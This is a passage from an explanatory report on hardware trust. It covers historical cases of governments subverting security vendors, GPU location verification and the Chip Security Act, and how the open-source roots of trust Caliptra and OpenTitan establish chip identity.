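If she thinks only one in four would have become public, her belief should fall only to about 8%. The starting figure is invented, but the lower chance of disclosure seems closer to the truth. The company that defeated the government over Section 702 won its first ruling in 2022, but the public could not read it until August 2023, after the government had blacked out the company's name and type of service. The British demand to Apple became known through a leak. The victim of a forged attestation report would also be unlikely to expose the operation.

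These cases also show that companies fight orders, sometimes successfully, and that some disputes eventually become public. A secret programme involving many certificates over many years would be much harder to hide than a single forgery.

Another possible reason for the lack of a public case is that governments have an easier option. Section 702 clearly covered American cloud companies long before 2024. An agency could direct one of them to give the agency's technicians access to a server. The technicians could then try to extract the attestation key, as the TEE.fail researchers did without Intel's help. The agency would need a chipmaker's help more if the server belonged to a French company in France, but it would also have to get into that company's data centre or intercept the developer's connection.

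## Have security vendors been secretly subverted before?

Intelligence agencies have secretly owned an encryption company, promoted a random number generator whose output they could probably predict, stolen vendors' keys and tampered with equipment on its way to customers. None of the publicly known cases involves the attestation keys of Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, but they show how such operations work and become public.

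| Case | What happened | Time until the public knew | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Two spy agencies bought the company | About 50 years | Leaked internal histories |
| Dual EC in RSA's software | RSA adopted a suspect NSA design | 3 years to a warning, 9 to the Snowden documents | Researchers, then a leak |
| Juniper firewalls | Intruders altered the code | 3 years | The company's own review |
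| SecurID | Intruders stole customers' secrets | About two weeks | The company's own staff |
| Gemalto | British and US agencies reportedly stole SIM keys | About 5 years | Snowden documents |
| Stuxnet | Attackers used two companies' signing keys | About 5 months | An antivirus firm |
| Interception of parcels | The NSA altered equipment in transit | At least 3 years | Snowden documents |
| Clipper chip | The US government proposed a chip it could unlock | None | The government announced it |
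| ROCA | Infineon made a mistake | About 5 years | Academic researchers |

### A company that spy agencies owned

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company in 1970 for about $5.75 million. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), published in the Washington Post, reconstructs the operation from internal CIA and BND histories.

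The agencies gained control of Crypto gradually. In 1951 its founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved. By 1967 the NSA was designing the internal workings of a new electronic model. The model's output looked random but repeated often enough for the NSA to find the pattern. Crypto made a secure version for friendly governments and a weak one for the rest. In some years, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded had been encrypted on Crypto's machines.

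The chief executives knew who owned the company, but most employees didn't. Engineers kept noticing that the algorithms were weak. In 1977 Crypto fired an engineer who had apparently repaired Syria's machines without permission. Another engineer designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it would be unable to break it, and Crypto had put the algorithm in 50 machines before managers noticed. The agencies then recruited a Swedish mathematician to design subtler weaknesses. These had to escape the usual statistical tests and, if anyone found them, look like "implementation or human errors".

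Several other governments knew. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation), found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993. The service collected technical details so that it could break the weak machines too, and it did not tell any defence minister for 26 years.

Customers' suspicions did little damage to the operation. Argentina suspected its machines were compromised after it lost the Falklands War in 1982, but it kept buying after Crypto's mathematician reassured it. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992, held him for nine months and then resumed its purchases almost immediately. The BND sold its share in 1993 because it feared exposure. The CIA continued the operation until 2018, and the full story became public in 2020. The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto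 because they suspected it of Western ties.

The Swiss committee believes that Switzerland itself never received weak machines, partly because the authorities could inspect the devices or influence their design. It thinks this is possible only with suppliers that develop and build the devices in Switzerland. It concludes that the government should not buy encryption from foreign suppliers, but few countries could follow that advice for server processors.

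### A standard that may have had a secret key

Dual EC is a random number generator that the NSA promoted and NIST made part of a federal standard in 2006. It uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve and a secret internal number, s. In simplified form, each step computes:

output = most of the x-coordinate of s × Q

next secret number = the x-coordinate of s × P

Whoever chose the points could have arranged that P = d × Q and kept d secret. That person could reconstruct the point s × Q from the output and multiply it by d:

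d × (s × Q) = s × P

This gives the next secret number, and with it every later output. Nobody knows a practical way to do this without d. Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson publicly described the problem in 2007.

The security company RSA made Dual EC the default in its BSAFE programming toolkit in 2004. Menn (2013) reported for Reuters in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that RSA received $10 million in a deal that set this default. The sum was more than a third of the relevant division's revenue the previous year. Several current and former employees told him that government officials had misled RSA about the design.

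RSA "categorically" denied that it had made a secret contract to include a generator it knew to be flawed. In a statement published by GeekWire, it explained that the NSA had a trusted role in the industry in 2004. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why RSA kept the generator as the default for six years after the Microsoft researchers' warning. According to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, RSA changed the default only after NIST withdrew its recommendation of the generator in September 2013. NIST acted because documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden strongly implied that the NSA had built in the weakness.

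Juniper Networks added Dual EC to its NetScreen firewalls in 2008, a year after the warning. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) reports that the US Defense Department required the algorithm for some future contracts, and that Juniper's engineers knew about the suspected backdoor.

Juniper later claimed to have two safeguards. It used its own Q, though it has never explained how it chose that point, and it passed the output through a second generator. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, found that a programming error stopped the second generator from ever running in the default configuration. An accredited laboratory had certified the product without noticing. The researchers then put their own Q into a Juniper device they had bought and could decrypt its protected connections from recorded traffic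 alone. Because Juniper's code revealed 30 of the coordinate's 32 bytes, they had to try at most 65,536 possibilities for the other two.

In 2012 intruders did much the same to Juniper's real product. They replaced Q in the source code, and Juniper distributed the result to its customers for three years. Bloomberg attributes the change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. Juniper detected a break-in in 2012 but mistook it for ordinary theft of company secrets. It found the altered code in a 2015 review. Checkoway and colleagues explain that testing the firewalls could not have revealed the change, because the output looked as random as before.

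The weakness was already there, so the Chinese hackers only had to change who could use it. A chipmaker that wrote special firmware for its own government would run the same risk of outsiders taking it over.

### Stolen secrets

RSA's SecurID tokens are small devices that display a new login code about every minute. Each calculates its codes from a secret number called a seed, and RSA kept backup copies of its customers' seeds on one server. In March 2011, hackers working for the Chinese military spent nine hours copying the seeds, according to WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told*.

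RSA announced the breach nine days after an administrator noticed an odd login. A member of its legal team had suggested that it need not tell customers, but the chief executive, Art Coviello, insisted on telling them. RSA's *Required Actions for SecurID Installations* still assured customers that the stolen information "does not enable a successful direct attack". In June, Coviello confirmed that hackers had used the information in an attack on the defence company Lockheed Martin.

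Coviello and other former RSA executives now dispute that the RSA breach led to the intrusion at Lockheed. The evidence favours Lockheed's account. A source at the company told WIRED that staff had watched the intruders enter SecurID codes and then keep trying codes from tokens the company had already replaced.

A chipmaker that stores the secrets behind its chips' keys, as AMD almost certainly does, has to protect a similar collection. RSA's parent company could at least consider replacing 40 million tokens, but a chipmaker can't replace a secret fused into a server processor without replacing the processor.

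Gemalto, a Dutch company, was the world's largest maker of SIM cards. Each card holds a key that it shares with the phone network. In February 2015 The Intercept reported, based on Snowden's documents, that British and American agencies had stolen such keys in large numbers in 2010, partly by intercepting them on their way to phone companies. After a six-day investigation, Gemalto concluded that the agencies had probably broken into its office network but could not have stolen keys on a massive scale, so the extent of the theft remains disputed. Unlike a stolen attestation key, a stolen SIM key lets an eavesdropper decrypt calls recorded earlier on older networks.

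Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, relied on signing keys stolen from Realtek and JMicron, two Taiwanese chip companies, to make Windows accept parts of its code as genuine. The attackers are widely believed to be the United States and Israel, and nobody has publicly established how they got the keys. The worm spread far beyond its target, and a Belarusian antivirus firm found it in June 2010 while investigating a customer's malfunctioning computers. Verisign, which had certified both companies, revoked their certificates within weeks, but no outside authority could revoke a chipmaker's root key.

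### Equipment intercepted in transit

In 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an NSA document from June 2010 that describes how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to foreign customers. Staff opened the parcels at a secret location, installed hidden surveillance components, resealed the boxes and sent them on. A photograph shows them opening a box from the network equipment maker Cisco.

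Cisco said it had not cooperated, and its chief executive complained to President Obama. The company later offered to ship equipment to decoy addresses for its most worried customers. An agency could also intercept a confidential computing server in transit and fit it with equipment like that used in the TEE.fail attack.

### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the US government openly proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls in a way the government could unlock. Each chip had its own built-in key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of a copy. Police with legal authority could combine the halves to decrypt a suspect's calls. The NSA calls such a design "nobody but us".

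The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the government's access while keeping the encryption. Companies and civil liberties groups campaigned against the plan, led in part by RSA, which later adopted Dual EC. Few people bought the phones, and the government gave up within about three years.

### An honest error

ROCA was a flaw in software by Infineon, a German chipmaker, that created RSA keys inside smart cards and security chips. An RSA key depends on two large secret prime numbers. To save time, Infineon's code chose only primes of the form

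p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is a fixed number and only k and a are random. This made the primes far easier to find. In 2017 the researchers who discovered the flaw, led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, estimated that breaking a common 2,048-bit key would cost at most about $40,000. Estonia had to suspend the certificates of roughly 760,000 national identity cards.

Affected Infineon chips had been on the market since at least 2012, and some had passed official security certification. Infineon's code was secret, but researchers noticed a pattern in the public keys of a kind that Dual EC's output does not contain.

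There is no evidence that Infineon acted deliberately, or that AMD did when it used a published example key to check its microcode. But the rules for Crypto's algorithms required weaknesses that could pass for mistakes, so the fact that a flaw looks accidental is only weak evidence that it was.

### How much do these cases say about chipmakers?

States have repeatedly targeted companies that others trust for security, and have sometimes kept it secret for decades. The known cases can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many companies refused to cooperate or how many operations are still secret. Snowden alone supplied the public evidence for Gemalto and the intercepted parcels, and most of the evidence for the NSA's role in Dual EC. Without his leaks, the list of known cases would be much shorter.

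Chipmakers also differ from Crypto AG, which had about 250 employees in the 1970s and shares that did not carry their owners' names. No agency could secretly buy Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, whose shares trade publicly. A payment like the one RSA reportedly received would matter little to any of them.

The common argument that no chipmaker would risk its reputation is strongest when customers know about the weakness, as they did with Clipper. Adding a secretly weakened component has sometimes been in a company's commercial interest. Juniper reportedly added Dual EC to win government contracts. Exposure hasn't always ruined the company, either. Hewlett Packard Enterprise bought Juniper for about $14 billion in 2025, ten years after the altered code became public. A chipmaker caught forging attestation might suffer more, because trust is most of what attestation offers, but its customers would have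 few other suppliers.

Outside researchers have been better at finding weaknesses than at getting companies to remove them. They identified the problem with Dual EC within about a year of its standardisation, yet RSA kept using it and Juniper adopted it. Intel and AMD processors now get far more expert attention than Crypto's machines did, so anyone who builds a weakness into every chip risks having it discovered, particularly if it affects something outsiders can measure.

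### One forged certificate

Scrutiny helps much less against a single forged attestation certificate than against weak machines like Crypto AG's, which the company's engineers had to build and customers kept in their offices for years. A forged certificate might exist for a few minutes, reach one victim and require only a handful of people with access to the signing key.

Suppose each use of a forged certificate has an independent 1% chance of discovery, a figure chosen only for illustration. The chance that somebody discovers at least one of n uses is

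1 − 0.99ⁿ

For one use this is 1%. For 100 uses it is about 63%, and for 1,000 it is almost certain.

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified websites, and created a false certificate for Google. Somebody used it to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. This went on for weeks, until an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to certify Google's sites. Other browsers had accepted the certificate. DigiNotar went bankrupt within a month of the user's report.

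Even with so many victims, the discovery depended on one browser that had a record of what to expect. The developer would get a similar warning only if she kept her own list of expected chips.

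## Could attestation be used to track or disable chips abroad?

Attestation can show roughly where a GPU is, because the time the GPU's signed answer takes to reach a verifier puts an upper limit on how far away it is. American lawmakers want to use such checks to combat the smuggling of AI chips to China. NVIDIA could also use its control of certificates to make other people's software reject a GPU, but no public evidence shows that it can switch one off remotely.

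### Measuring distance with a signature

Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains the method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends the GPU a fresh challenge, as in ordinary attestation, and also measures how long the signed answer takes to return.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back. For a round trip of t milliseconds:

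greatest distance = 200 km × t ÷ 2

A reply after 10 ms therefore puts the GPU within about 1,000 km of the server. Radio signals and some newer fibres are faster, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a very cautious verifier would assume 1,500 km. Several landmark servers can narrow the area, because the GPU must be within range of all of them. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. By the formula above, that accuracy would require a reply within about a third of a millisecond.

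Most replies are much slower because cables take indirect routes, routers hold up traffic, and the GPU needs time to sign. These delays can make a GPU seem farther away than it is, but never closer, so a late reply doesn't prove that anyone has moved it. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result, which removes most of the effect of congestion. Signing time is harder to remove. If signing takes 50 ms and the server has no estimate to subtract, the limit on the GPU's distance grows by 5,000 km, and the test can no longer distinguish Malaysia from China.

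Suppose a smuggler registers a GPU in Kuala Lumpur, then sends it to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, and leaves a small computer in Kuala Lumpur to relay messages. The relay would get past a check of the GPU's internet address, but not a strict timing test. Only the GPU can sign the reply, so the verifier's challenge still has to travel to Shenzhen and back, which takes at least 25 ms in fibre. But if the verifier accepts replies that take up to 40 ms, to allow for slow networks, the GPU may pass.

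The test can fail even without a relay when countries are close together. Guangzhou is about 800 km from Hanoi, so a 10 ms reply to a server in Hanoi could have come from southern China.

The test also locates the signing key, which is normally inside the GPU. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave a copy in Kuala Lumpur and pass every time. TEE.fail extracted such keys from Intel processors but not from NVIDIA's GPUs. A smuggler could more easily keep the GPU offline. The verifier would then learn only that the GPU had stopped responding, though that may be enough to start an investigation or stop further sales to the same buyer.

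The method would be cheap. According to Transformer, IAPS researchers estimate that the firmware update could cost less than $1 million. They expect the system to need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Developers have demonstrated the method on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks.

### The first bill and the H20 summons

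Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and other representatives introduced a matching bill in the House. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for the government to explore location verification. Around the same time, a Financial Times investigation found that NVIDIA chips worth $1 billion had secretly reached China in three months.

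On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a weaker GPU designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The US government had just agreed to let NVIDIA resume sales of the chip. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking and said American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature, but it published no technical evidence.

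NVIDIA denied it with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the slogan in defence of the bill. In a post that August, NVIDIA's chief security officer compared a built-in kill switch to the Clipper chip. He argued that features such as finding or wiping a lost phone are different because they are optional software that the user controls.

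Outsiders cannot fully confirm the denial because the GPU's firmware is closed. But the regulator based its case on what Americans had proposed or thought possible, which does not show that the H20 contained a hidden function.

### NVIDIA's fleet software

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centres. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it uses server data and communication delays to assess whether GPUs are at authorised locations. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes the tool as free and open source, and says it also checks the integrity of GPUs cryptographically. At the launch, NVIDIA said the tool was optional and could read data from a GPU but not change the GPU's settings.

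The semiconductor industry still opposed compulsory tracking. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 that month, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

In November, Foster gave a different account of NVIDIA's view, telling MIT Technology Review that its representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", but had never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises the interview, adds that NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account. The H100 demonstration and NVIDIA's software make Foster's account believable. The association could still be right that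 nobody has tested such checks on hundreds of thousands of GPUs whose owners may be trying to cheat.

On November 30, NVIDIA announced that it will require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs for AI) outside the United States. The tool will let them prove the identity and location of their GPUs in audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA has not given a start date, Voltgrid News reports. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covered an earlier report that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

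The distinction drawn in August 2025 between optional software and built-in control has therefore weakened. A neocloud in Malaysia can still decide what runs on its servers, but it may have to run this tool to keep buying from NVIDIA. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a Malaysian hub, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for GPUs.

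### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act has moved close to becoming law. Support for chip restrictions grew in November after a spy scandal involving NVIDIA's leadership, and House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence authorisation act, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had needed only his approval to include the Chip Security Act. As of December 4, negotiators had not published the final text.

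The detailed version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House defence bill in June is much looser than the original. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips, and the department could choose among:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular declarations by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for
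- timing checks through a landmark server
- any other method that the department considers convincing

The "attestations" in the bill are company declarations made by people, unrelated to a chip's signature. The department could apply different methods to different regions and companies, so the law might never require a GPU to answer a challenge. In July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) had already made timing checks only one of several options.

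Huizenga's version covers data-centre GPUs and similar chips, but not the Intel and AMD processors that run confidential virtual machines. It does not apply to chips inside the United States. The department could keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. It could also waive the requirements if they harmed American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would require the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. That suggests the government would run a modest licensing and reporting operation and the companies would do most of the checking.

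Some supporters of tracking think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. She also objects that stronger mechanisms might not be required until about four years after the law passes. The committee text she quotes would have required companies to report chips that failed a check, but Huizenga's June version only allows the department to demand such reports.

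### Locating a GPU and switching it off

Tracking and disabling chips involve four separate powers, which differ in what happens to the GPU, though public debate often treats them as one.

| Power | Effect on a GPU abroad | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Locating it | Shows roughly where it is, while it is online and running the right software | Exists, and Congress may make some form of tracking compulsory |
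| Refusing attestation | NVIDIA's service gives no pass, but the GPU still computes | Technically possible, with no known use against a country |
| Revoking its certificate | Verifiers that check for revocation reject it, but the GPU still computes | Exists for security, with no known use against a country |
| Switching it off | The GPU stops working | Alleged by China's regulator and denied by NVIDIA |

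NVIDIA could have its online attestation service reject a particular customer's requests, but the customer could fall back on a local verifier for a while.

Revocation is harder to avoid. The developer could write a verifier that ignores NVIDIA's revocation list, but she would also lose its warnings about stolen keys, and her clients would probably still check the list.

Neither power affects ordinary computing, which doesn't require attestation. If NVIDIA revoked the certificates of every GPU in a Paris data centre, a laboratory could still train a model there without confidential mode, but the developer could not unlock her weights on those GPUs. A country that relies more on confidential computing is therefore more vulnerable if a chipmaker withdraws its approval.

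Switching off a GPU would require code that makes it stop working, which NVIDIA could write because it signs the firmware. It has limited its products before. In 2021, it openly sold gaming GPUs with a firmware and driver restriction that roughly halved their speed at mining the cryptocurrency ether. The owner of a GPU already abroad would normally have to install the new firmware, and could refuse if they feared a shutdown. The Chinese regulator suspected a shutdown function that was present from the start, which would not require the owner to install anything.

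Foster wants to go further than the Chip Security Act. He plans a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a check of that licence before the GPU could connect. If the GPU itself enforced the check, withholding the licence would have much the same effect as switching the GPU off.

### Is a location check a backdoor?

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that supports the Chip Security Act, argues that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The June text is narrower, providing that nothing in the section directs the department to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or seriously undermine its cybersecurity. Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The clause does not forbid NVIDIA from adding such a mechanism itself or limit the government's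 other export powers.

Supporters' better argument is that the timing check does not need the hidden access that a backdoor gives. It uses a key already in the GPU and an exchange that confidential computing customers rely on anyway. The reply contains the GPU's identity but nothing from its memory. The owner also knows about the check, because the rules are public.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location features could compromise the systems they run on. The risk is real because any program that answers messages from the internet could contain a flaw, but it is smaller if the program is short, open to inspection and separate from customers' data. A central record of every exported AI chip's location would also be a valuable target for spies.

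The political objection is harder to answer. Foreign buyers may see tracking as proof that the US government intends to control the chips it lets them buy. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to add the chip bills to the defence act, calling it a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Critics cited by Transformer warn that buyers could turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, although these remain far behind in quality and scale.

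Buyers also have a practical reason to worry about location records. Today NVIDIA might struggle to revoke the certificates of all its GPUs in one country, because companies resell and move the GPUs. An up-to-date register would show which GPUs are there. The Chip Security Act doesn't order anyone to use the register that way, but a later law or export rule could, after buyers had already installed the GPUs in their data centres.

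## How do the open-source roots of trust Caliptra and OpenTitan work?

Caliptra and OpenTitan are open designs for a root of trust, the part of a computer that starts first, checks the firmware that loads after it and signs reports about what is running. Their developers publish the circuit design as well as the code, so outsiders can read far more than Intel, AMD or NVIDIA have released about their security hardware. Neither is a trusted execution environment, because neither encrypts a virtual machine's memory or keeps the host out of it. The designs could still change how a chip proves its identity and who can load firmware onto it.

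### Inside the processor or beside it

Caliptra is a block of circuitry that a chipmaker builds into a larger chip, such as a processor, a GPU or a storage controller. It takes up less than one square millimetre. The complete version 2.1 has about 1.64 million logic gates, about 62% of which perform cryptography or store and move keys, according to the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). OpenTitan's first product, Earl Grey, is a separate security chip that a computer manufacturer puts on the board next to the main processor.

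A separate chip can check the firmware stored on the board before the processor loads it. But according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for version 2.1, an attacker with reasonable skill can get around such a chip by tampering with the wires between it and the memory. The attacker could then send the approved firmware to the security chip and different firmware to the processor. A security block inside the processor is much harder to bypass this way, and it can also record settings that are invisible from outside, such as whether debugging is on.

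A computer manufacturer can add an OpenTitan chip without asking Intel or AMD. On the developer's server, the chip could confirm that the board's start-up firmware is genuine, but it could not replace AMD's signature on an attestation report, because only something inside AMD's processor can observe what the processor is doing. Caliptra is therefore more important for confidential computing, because it goes inside the processor.

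The two projects overlap. OpenTitan also has a version called Darjeeling for building into larger chips. lowRISC's *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026) announced that in August 2026 OpenTitan began working with the company Sesame AI on a smaller integrated version for wearable devices. Caliptra's developers are adapting some of OpenTitan's circuits for their own design, so a flaw in a shared part could affect both.

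### How a chip with Caliptra starts

Caliptra uses an identity scheme called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard from an industry body, the Trusted Computing Group. DICE begins with one secret and mixes the fingerprint of each program into it before that program runs:

next secret = HMAC(current secret, fingerprint of the next program ‖ settings)

HMAC is a hash that also takes a secret key as input. Nobody can work backwards from one secret to the previous one, and a program with a single changed bit gets a completely different secret.

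The manufacturer burns the seed of a "unique device secret" into the chip's fuses in encrypted form. Each time the chip starts from cold, it goes through these steps:

1. Caliptra's hardware decrypts the device secret, derives a first secret from it and erases the original. No software ever sees it.
2. Boot code in read-only memory (ROM) uses the first secret to derive the chip's permanent identity key, called IDevID.
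3. The ROM mixes in any random numbers that the chip's owner added after delivery, and derives a second identity key, LDevID. The IDevID key signs a certificate for it.
4. The ROM checks the signatures on Caliptra's updatable firmware, which consists of a small first stage and a larger runtime program.
5. The ROM mixes the first stage's fingerprint, the chip's debug settings and the owner's public key into the secret. It derives a new key pair for the first stage and signs a certificate for it with the LDevID key.
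6. The first stage does the same for the runtime program, then passes on the new secret and withholds its own.
7. The runtime program derives keys for other parts of the chip and signs attestation reports.

Withholding the secret in the sixth step limits the damage from a flaw in the runtime program, which is the largest and most exposed part. An attacker who took over this program could misuse its key but could not certify a different runtime program, because only the first stage's key can sign that certificate. Once the owner installs a repaired version, the chip gets new keys, and the stolen key works only with a certificate that identifies the flawed version.

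### What the verifier receives

A verifier gets a chain of certificates, each with information about one layer.

| Certificate | What signs it | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|
| IDevID | The manufacturer's certificate authority | The chip is genuine |
| LDevID | The IDevID key | The chip's identity since its owner set it up |
| First-stage firmware | The LDevID key | The firmware's fingerprint, the debug state, and the keys of the manufacturer and owner |
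| Runtime firmware | The first stage's key | The firmware's fingerprint and security version |
| Reporting key | The runtime program's key | Measurements of the rest of the chip |

The manufacturer is still at the top of the certificate chain. If it certified a fake chip, the chain would verify, just as it would with the chipmakers' existing keys. The IDevID certificate expires in the year 9999, and the chip cannot renew it.

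The chain improves on AMD's reports, which identify firmware only by version number. Altered Caliptra firmware would have a different fingerprint, and a verifier would notice the difference by comparing it with the fingerprint of firmware built from the published source code. A manufacturer could evade this check if it had kept a copy of the device secret, because it could then compute the keys that the unaltered firmware would have received.

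Caliptra also records which firmware has run since the chip's last cold start. Suppose a cloud provider updates Caliptra from version A to B to C without restarting the server. If B has a serious flaw, an attacker might have exploited it before C was installed. Caliptra keeps a running fingerprint of the updates, built up like a virtual machine's measurement, in registers that software can add to but not reset.

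The provider supplies a log of the updates. The verifier recomputes the final value from the log and can see whether B ever ran. The provider could not leave B out of the log, because the recomputed value would not match.

How far the developer could rely on the measurements of the rest of the chip depends on how the manufacturer connects Caliptra. In the original arrangement, now called passive mode, the larger chip's own boot code measures the other firmware and gives the results to Caliptra to sign. The boot code could supply false results, and CHIPS Alliance lists no countermeasure for this in its table of threats. In the newer subsystem mode, Caliptra itself checks and authorises the other firmware before it runs, which removes much of this weakness.

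Putting the chip in debug mode erases Caliptra's keys. Caliptra then uses a publicly known test value in place of the device secret, so the chip cannot sign with its real identity.

### Two signatures on the firmware

Caliptra's firmware needs the manufacturer's signature. The manufacturer burns a fingerprint of its public keys into fuses and can later burn another fuse to revoke one key and switch to the next. The older AMD processors that the Berlin team studied had no such option, so a manufacturer using Caliptra could recover much better from the theft of a firmware signing key.

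The chip's owner also signs the firmware. If the owner has put a fingerprint of its keys in the fuses, the ROM rejects any firmware that doesn't have both signatures. Otherwise, the ROM takes the owner's key from the firmware package and records it in the first-stage certificate, where a verifier can check it.

A government that compelled only the manufacturer, or a thief who had only its signing key, therefore could not load altered Caliptra firmware onto a chip with the owner's keys in its fuses. This would help a French company that bought its own servers. It helps the developer much less, because the cloud provider owns the server she rents. A dishonest provider with a stolen copy of the manufacturer's key could supply both signatures, and she would have to detect the altered firmware by its fingerprint.

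### Keeping the device secret from the manufacturer

Intel and AMD can almost certainly compute the private keys of many of their chips. Caliptra lets a manufacturer make chips whose private keys it can't compute. In subsystem mode, the chip can generate the device secret with its own random number generator, take it from outside equipment, or combine the two. It then sends the manufacturer a request that contains only a public key, and the manufacturer signs the certificate.

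If the chip generated the secret by itself, the manufacturer would not need to learn it. But the certificate fields that the specification requires don't record which method the manufacturer used, so a customer would have to trust the manufacturer's account. Encrypting the fuses does little to stop a determined thief, since every chip of the same model uses the same key. CHIPS Alliance considers such shared keys low-value because an attacker can get them by destroying one chip.

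After delivery, the owner can have the chip burn the third step's random numbers, up to two 16-byte values, into spare fuses. Someone who copied the device secret at the factory then cannot compute the resulting LDevID key. The owner records the new public key and accepts only that one from then on.

Unlike a record of an AMD chip's key, this record would protect a buyer against a manufacturer that knew only the device secret. It would also stay valid after security updates, because the firmware's fingerprint enters the calculation only at the next layer.

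CHIPS Alliance acknowledges gaps in this protection. An attacker who already has the device secret could intercept the first registration and substitute a false key, so the owner has to register over a connection that outsiders can't reach. No service revokes LDevID certificates, so owners have to keep their own revocation lists. Each fuse can be programmed only once, and a second-hand buyer may find both slots full. A tenant has to rely on the cloud provider to have done all this properly.

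Tenants may eventually be able to do something similar. Jeff Andersen of Google and Fabrizio Damato of AMD have worked on a specification that lets data-centre operators and their customers install their own identity certificates on a chip, according to CHIPS Alliance (2026). The chip generates a new key pair and signs a request that ties the key pair to the chip's existing identity and firmware. The developer could check a chip once through the manufacturer's certificates and later recognise it by her own certificate. Caliptra's developers expect to adopt the specification, but the standard that would make it work across manufacturers' chips does not yet include it.

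### What versions 2.0 and 2.1 added

Caliptra 1.0 provided identity and measurement. Version 2.0, which the project's roadmap listed for April 2025, added subsystem mode, with a second small processor for the manufacturer's own firmware, a controller for the fuses and a way to reload damaged firmware. It also added hardware for ML-DSA-87, a post-quantum signature scheme. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 in October 2025, with ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on encryption keys, and a key-management system for storage drives.

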